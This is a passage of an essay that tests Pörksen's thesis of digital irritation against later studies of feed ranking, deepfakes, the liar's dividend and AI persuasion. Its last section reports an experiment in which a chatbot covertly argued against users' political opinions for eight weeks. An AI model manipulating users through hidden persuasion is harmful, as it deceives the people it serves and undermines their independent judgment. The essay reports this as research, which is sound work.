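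Media maturity can therefore help mainly with people who would be embarrassed to find that they had spread a lie. They may well be the majority, in which case teaching it would be worth a great deal. Trust in people's capacity to learn is a good reason to test this, but it doesn't show that the teaching works. A sensible trial would introduce the subject in some schools and, a year later, compare what their pupils pass on with what pupils elsewhere pass on.

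Another difficulty is who gets to call whom immature. Johach quotes Pörksen's complaint about the *Verpöbelung* of communication, a word built on *Pöbel*, "rabble". In the volume on insults that Weidacher reviewed, the scholar Roman Widder traces *Pöbel* from the 16th century to the *pöbeln* of today's politics. He argues that politicians who dismiss demonstrators in such terms insult them in turn and deny that they are fit for reasoned debate, which suits those who already hold power. Pörksen wants a debate that everybody can join, but a society that prides itself on its editorial manners could easily use them to shut out people who are clumsy and angry but right. Pörksen's rule about hearing the other side would have to cover them too.

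### From diagnosis to catchphrase

Two years after *Die große Gereiztheit*, Hanser published *Die Kunst des Miteinander-Redens* ("The Art of Talking with Each Other"), a book on dialogue that Pörksen wrote with the psychologist Friedemann Schulz von Thun. Its blurb echoes the earlier title, recommending the book as urgently needed "in times of great irritation". By then, the publisher could assume that customers would agree with what Pörksen had set out to demonstrate in 2018.

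In *Vom Hass zur Solidarität* ("From Hatred to Solidarity"), an essay on new books, the literary scholar Heinritz (2026) writes that the phrase is "going around". His sentence mentions Thomas Mann's *Zauberberg* but not Pörksen, and he warns that comparisons with the eve of the First World War may be superficial. Just before this, he cites police figures on insults and slander against public figures, which rose from 1,404 recorded offences in 2022 to 4,439 in a later year. Such a count also rises when politicians report more of the abuse they receive, and it doesn't measure the mood of society as a whole.

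Weidacher is more careful with the phrase "great irritation" than people who use it as a slogan. He questions whether Pörksen established that the irritation exists or merely postulated it. He also writes that people generally "feel" an increase in abusive speech, which leaves open whether abuse has in fact increased.

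## How the diagnosis has held up since AI-generated content spread

When *Die große Gereiztheit* was new, the media scholar Hermann Rotermund made a complaint similar to Weidacher's, but about a whole group of books. In *Disruptionen in den Medien und durch die Medien* ("Disruptions in the Media and through the Media"), he lists Pörksen's book among "alarmist" titles that blame changes in the media for populism and other unwelcome developments. He argues that such books point to the excitement and hatred in online posts but usually neither show nor examine what those posts do to society. Some authors, he says, seem to assume that media can decisively shape what people think and do, an idea he thinks sets media psychology back more than fifty years.

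Rotermund cites an academic volume from 2000 on the decay of the public sphere. Its contributors seemed to agree that the internet could help democracy, and they blamed television for the decay. He writes that almost twenty years later, nobody had settled whether television was responsible.

Rotermund criticises the group and does not examine Pörksen's book closely. He says that researchers lack the instruments and data to establish cause and effect, but without them he can't support his own conclusion that the media bear little responsibility and are merely the windows through which people watch society change. Still, his complaint about missing evidence applies to the weakest step in Pörksen's argument, the claim that what people see online makes them irritable. Researchers have since built some of the missing instruments.

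### What ranked feeds do to anger

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user first, and the researchers compared these with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to react to them. Participants rated both sets, mixed in random order.

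The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the comparison tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, which social scientists usually call a medium-sized difference. They also expressed more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations, and left readers feeling somewhat worse about that side. The comparison tweets came from accounts the users had chosen themselves, so the users' choice of whom to follow can't explain the difference.

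This is good evidence for Pörksen's claim, in his 2021 preface, that platforms favour whatever stirs emotion. It fits the word "irritation" less well, because users reported more of all four emotions in the survey, including happiness. *Erregung* ("agitation" or "excitement"), from his subtitle, describes the result better. Users also did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm picked for them.

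In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed what people saw on X, formerly Twitter. Their ten-day experiment ran in the summer of 2024, during the American election campaign, and 1,256 people completed it. The researchers used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. After three days with unchanged feeds, a browser extension moved such posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

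Participants rated their feelings towards supporters of the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up about 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up about 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers estimate that a shift of this size equals at least three years of change in American party hostility. Short surveys inside the feed also showed that anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 among those who saw fewer hostile posts and rose by about the same amount among those who saw more.

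The effect on anger did not show up in the survey after the experiment, and Piccardi and colleagues think it was probably short-lived. The survey may also have been too coarse to catch it, since it asked people how often they had felt each emotion over the past week and offered only five answers. Pörksen describes a lasting mood, but the experiment supports only the weaker claim that hostile posts made people angry while they were scrolling and left them a little colder towards their opponents.

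The experiment also bears on outrage cybernetics, Pörksen's feedback loop of angry reactions. If the loop works as he describes, people who see more hostile posts should post and share more. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference in posts, replies, reposts or likes. People with the more hostile feed did repost about twice as large a share of what they saw (1.07 per cent against 0.52), but this difference may be due to chance. The experiment also could not track effects on participants' followers, where a chain reaction would appear. It therefore supports the step from hostile posts to anger, but does not establish whether that anger leads to more posts.

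Participants whose feeds contained far fewer hostile posts used X about as much as before. This is good news for Pörksen's proposed platform council, because the obvious obstacle was that platforms would have to give up income. A larger study might still find a small drop in use.

Neither study shows that abolishing ranking would be enough. Piccardi and colleagues note that large experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election found no effect on polarisation when users got a simple chronological feed. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) gives another reason for caution. Its simulated network had 500 artificial users, each with the profile of a real American survey respondent, and a language model decided what each one posted and reposted and whom it followed. More partisan users gained slightly more followers and reposts, with correlations of about 0.1,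 where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. In one of the five runs, the correlation was close to zero.

Half of each simulated timeline consisted of popular posts by strangers, so the network did have a simple form of ranking. The result therefore doesn't prove that networks favour extreme voices even without an algorithm, which would fit Pörksen's 2018 emphasis on connection itself. When Larooij and Törnberg showed strangers' newest posts instead of popular ones, attention was spread more evenly, but the link between partisanship and reach became stronger. They suggest that extreme posts may stand out more against a neutral background. The artificial users may also exaggerate how partisans behave, and the simulation measured reach rather than anger.

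The evidence from real people therefore supports Pörksen's later explanation, that platforms reward agitation, more strongly than his earlier one, that connection alone produces it. This evidence also comes from the United States, and Johach already thought too many of the book's examples came from there.

### Who or what is behind the message

Pörksen's "modern Turing test", in which internet users have to guess who or what is behind a message, has become much harder since 2018. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people chat by text for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time and then say which was the human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a humanlike character, participants picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time, so they did worse than if they had guessed at random. The chatbot Eugene Goostman, Pörksen's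 example, had fooled a third of its judges.

People can no longer recognise a well-made deepfake (a realistic AI-made recording of something that never happened) with the naked eye or ear, according to Maria Pawelec, a Tübingen researcher who has studied deepfakes since 2020 and was quoted in Südwest Presse's *Tübingerin forscht zu Deepfakes*. More than four million people viewed an Instagram video of a passenger plane standing among cars on a motorway in Duisburg after an emergency landing, with a reporter at the scene. RC Trust's *When AI blurs the line* (2026), a notice from a German research centre, confirms that AI generated the whole video. The number of views does not measure how many people believed it, and a plane on a motorway is easy to check. But Pörksen's claim that people can't rely on their senses to judge where a message comes from is stronger now than when he made it.

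Newsrooms have the same problem, which matters because Pörksen wants everybody to learn from them. On 15 February 2026 the *heute-journal*, an evening news programme on the German public broadcaster ZDF, showed a report on the American immigration agency ICE. According to heise online's *ZDF*, the report contained an unlabelled video made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. ZDF at first spoke of a "technical error", then removed the clip and apologised. The report also used other footage out of context, and by the end of the week ZDF had recalled its New York correspondent, according to heise online's *ZDF recalls correspondent after AI fiasco*.

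Almost all German publishers and broadcasters had promised in their codes to keep a human in charge whenever they used AI. *KI im Mediensektor* (2026), an article on rules for AI in the media, treats the ZDF case as a sign of how much discipline it takes to keep that promise. The case is awkward for Pörksen's idea of an editorial society, because professionals with guidelines, colleagues and time to check broke the first of his five rules, to check first and publish later. But ZDF then had to correct the report, explain itself to the public and hold somebody responsible, which nobody demands of a person who forwards the Duisburg video.

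The philosopher's question of whether a machine can pass for a person may also distract from the more useful question of who is using the machine and why. In *Künstliche Intelligenz und Öffentlichkeit* ("Artificial Intelligence and the Public Sphere"), Stalder (2026) argues that people use AI to push public debate in the direction they want, and that AI is neither autonomous nor taking the debate over. On this view, a reader who recognises that a picture is artificial still needs to know who is spreading it and what they hope to gain. Pörksen's rules about sources and his proposed lessons in the analysis of power cover these questions.

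### Elections and forged evidence

Schlegel (2026) observes in *Was tun gegen Deepfakes?* ("What to Do about Deepfakes?") that before every election, people now fear a wave of disinformation that endangers democracy. In August 2026, with state elections approaching, the public radio station Deutschlandfunk ran the report *Deepfakes und Bot-Armeen* ("Deepfakes and Bot Armies", 2026) under the heading of a "war" against lies on the internet. This fear is much easier to document than actual damage to an election.

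Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, examined 78 known uses of AI in elections around the world that year. In half of them, nobody meant to deceive. Some campaigns, for example, used AI to produce ordinary advertising. Those who did mean to deceive could usually have made equally misleading content cheaply without AI.

In the Lisa case, an AI generator would have given the agitators a more convincing video than the old one they used, but their audience was already willing to believe what they saw. Any explanation of such episodes has to account for this willingness, and Pörksen at least tries to explain it.

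The count is dated, though, because it ended before OpenAI released Sora to the public. It also covers only cases that somebody noticed and recorded, so it may miss very good forgeries. *A new face of political advertising?* (2025) deals with synthetic images in Germany's 2025 federal election campaigns. As the title suggests, many of these images are advertising, like campaign posters. An artificial picture of a happy family under a party logo, for example, isn't presented as evidence of anything.

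Researchers disagree about how much harm even disinformation in general does. Franziska Martini and Wyn Brodersen review ten years of research in the Institut für Demokratie und Zivilgesellschaft's *Demokratiegefährdung online* (2025) ("Endangering Democracy Online"). In their title, they describe the field as contested and put a question mark after the danger to democracy. Rotermund left the question open in roughly the same way in 2018. However, Pörksen's crisis of truth can occur without forgeries that swing elections, because it depends on people no longer knowing what to trust.

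### Doubting what is real

People can also feel the suspicion that Pörksen calls "felt manipulation" towards genuine recordings. Anyone who appears in an embarrassing video can now say that AI made it. *Deepfakes*, a talk by Gregory (2025) at the Berlin conference re:publica, treats this as a threat alongside the fakes themselves. It draws on the work of a rapid response force at the human rights organisation WITNESS that examines suspected deepfakes from around the world.

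Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage that liars gain from general doubt. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) tested it with more than 15,000 American adults in *The Liar's Dividend*. Participants learned of a real scandal involving a politician. In some versions, the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. This won back some support among participants who had only read about the scandal, but mostly failed among those who had seen a video.

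At the time, then, people still trusted video enough to reject a false denial. But the data predate tools that can generate a convincing clip from a sentence of text. If people learn that any video may be artificial, false denials should begin to work against videos too. That seems likely, but it is a prediction, and somebody should repeat the experiment now.

Warnings about disinformation can add to the problem. Matthias Kettemann argues in Leibniz-HBI's *Ways Out of Digital Numbness* (2025) that people who talk too much about disinformation will soon see nothing else. He says constant talk of manipulation makes people feel powerless, and "anger entrepreneurs" then offer them simple culprits such as foreigners or public broadcasters. Like Pörksen, he states this without measuring it. His argument closely resembles Pörksen's own remark that alarmed commentators add to the nervousness they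 describe, and any book about a great irritation runs the same risk. Teachers face a similar difficulty, since they have to show pupils that a video can be fake without making them distrust every video.

"Die große Gereiztheit" (2018) is at its best when describing suspicion, and cheap video generators now give people a better reason for it. Pörksen did not foresee how useful this doubt would be to people caught on camera. In the chapter on authority, he argues that smartphones expose the powerful because a recording is hard to deny. If a minister can plausibly call the recording artificial, the powerful regain some of the control that Pörksen describes them losing.

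### What Pörksen has said since

Pörksen's next large book, *Zuhören* (2025, "Listening"), starts from a problem that *Die große Gereiztheit* left unsolved, which is why people so often fail to take in views other than their own. A summary for an event by the agency marbet (2025) gives his answer as "We hear what we feel". Everybody has a "deep story", formed by their own experiences, that determines what they notice and how they understand it. He also describes the riddle of "knowing ignorance", in which people have the information but do not let it reach them. *Tanz des Denkens* ("Dance of Thinking"), a review in Politik & Kultur, gives the example of the climate crisis, a truth that people mumble about and push aside.

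This brings Pörksen closer to Tichy's point that exposure alone changes little in an echo chamber. The protesters outside the Chancellery heard the police but did not listen to them in Pörksen's newer sense. His ideal of dialogue, in which everyone gives up the comfort of certainty, is even more demanding than the five editorial rules.

On 23 August 2026, Pörksen again argued for media maturity as a school subject, in Deutschlandfunk Kultur's radio feature *Gegen das Floskel-Fieber* ("Against the Fever of Empty Phrases"). In the *Stuttgarter Zeitung* interview *Medienforscher zieht im Interview düstere Bilanz* ("Media Researcher Takes Gloomy Stock") on 5 October, he said that "we are stuck in digital puberty". The interview's introduction summarises his view that society is helpless and overwhelmed in the face of disinformation and powerful technology companies.

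Neither statement commits Pörksen to a particular view of chatbots or deepfakes, but his metaphor has changed. In 2018 he wrote of a "mental puberty", which sounds like a phase that people grow out of, and eight years later he says they are stuck in it. This is hard to reconcile with the "grassroots revolution" he saw in 2022. Teachers, at least, seem willing to help. Schlegel, who runs deepfake workshops for them, takes the high attendance as a sign that they find the subject urgent.

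### Persuasion without an audience

All the cases so far involve something many people can see, such as a post, a video or a broadcast. A conversation with a chatbot is usually private, and AI has become very good at persuading people in conversation. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A study reported in ntv's *KI überzeugt bei Debatten mehr als echte Politiker* ("AI More Convincing in Debates than Real Politicians", 2026) found that language models can also imitate particular politicians and sound more convincing than the originals. The researchers warn that this would make it easy to manipulate political debates.

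Such results suggest a frightening possibility that a chatbot could gradually change its users' opinions without telling them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this in an experiment with 3,160 people. Whenever a certain economic policy came up, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's opinion. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people.

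For now, open advocacy looks far more powerful than hidden advocacy, the opposite of what a public preoccupied with hidden manipulation would expect. But the comparison does not prove that secrecy weakens persuasion. The hidden arguments appeared only when the policy came up, so people may have heard few of them, while the open conversation was entirely about the policy. Even a one-point effect could matter in a close election if a company used hidden persuasion on millions of people.

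The 21 points are also surprising given Pörksen's account of filter clash, in which opposing views irritate people. In the experiment, many people who met opposing arguments partly changed their minds. One likely reason is that the chats were private, so they didn't risk losing face in front of friends and opponents as they would in a public thread. This would support Pörksen's faith in dialogue, but it is worrying that a skilled persuader can argue for a false claim as well as a true one.

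Pörksen's theory of irritation explains little about this kind of influence. The clash of codes requires people to see one another, and outrage cybernetics requires reactions that others can react to, but a private conversation with a chatbot provides neither. It may change what someone thinks without making anyone angry, and it leaves journalists and the fifth power with nothing to pick up or correct. The Berlin police could deny the Lisa rumour within three days because it was public. If a chatbot told the same story to thousands of people separately, the police might not know about it.

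Eli Pariser's filter bubble, which Pörksen rejected, describes this situation better, because a chatbot with secret instructions is more like a filter bubble than a news feed full of strangers' quarrels is. But the effect after eight weeks was only one point, which shows that an invisible influence can exist as Pariser describes and still change very little.
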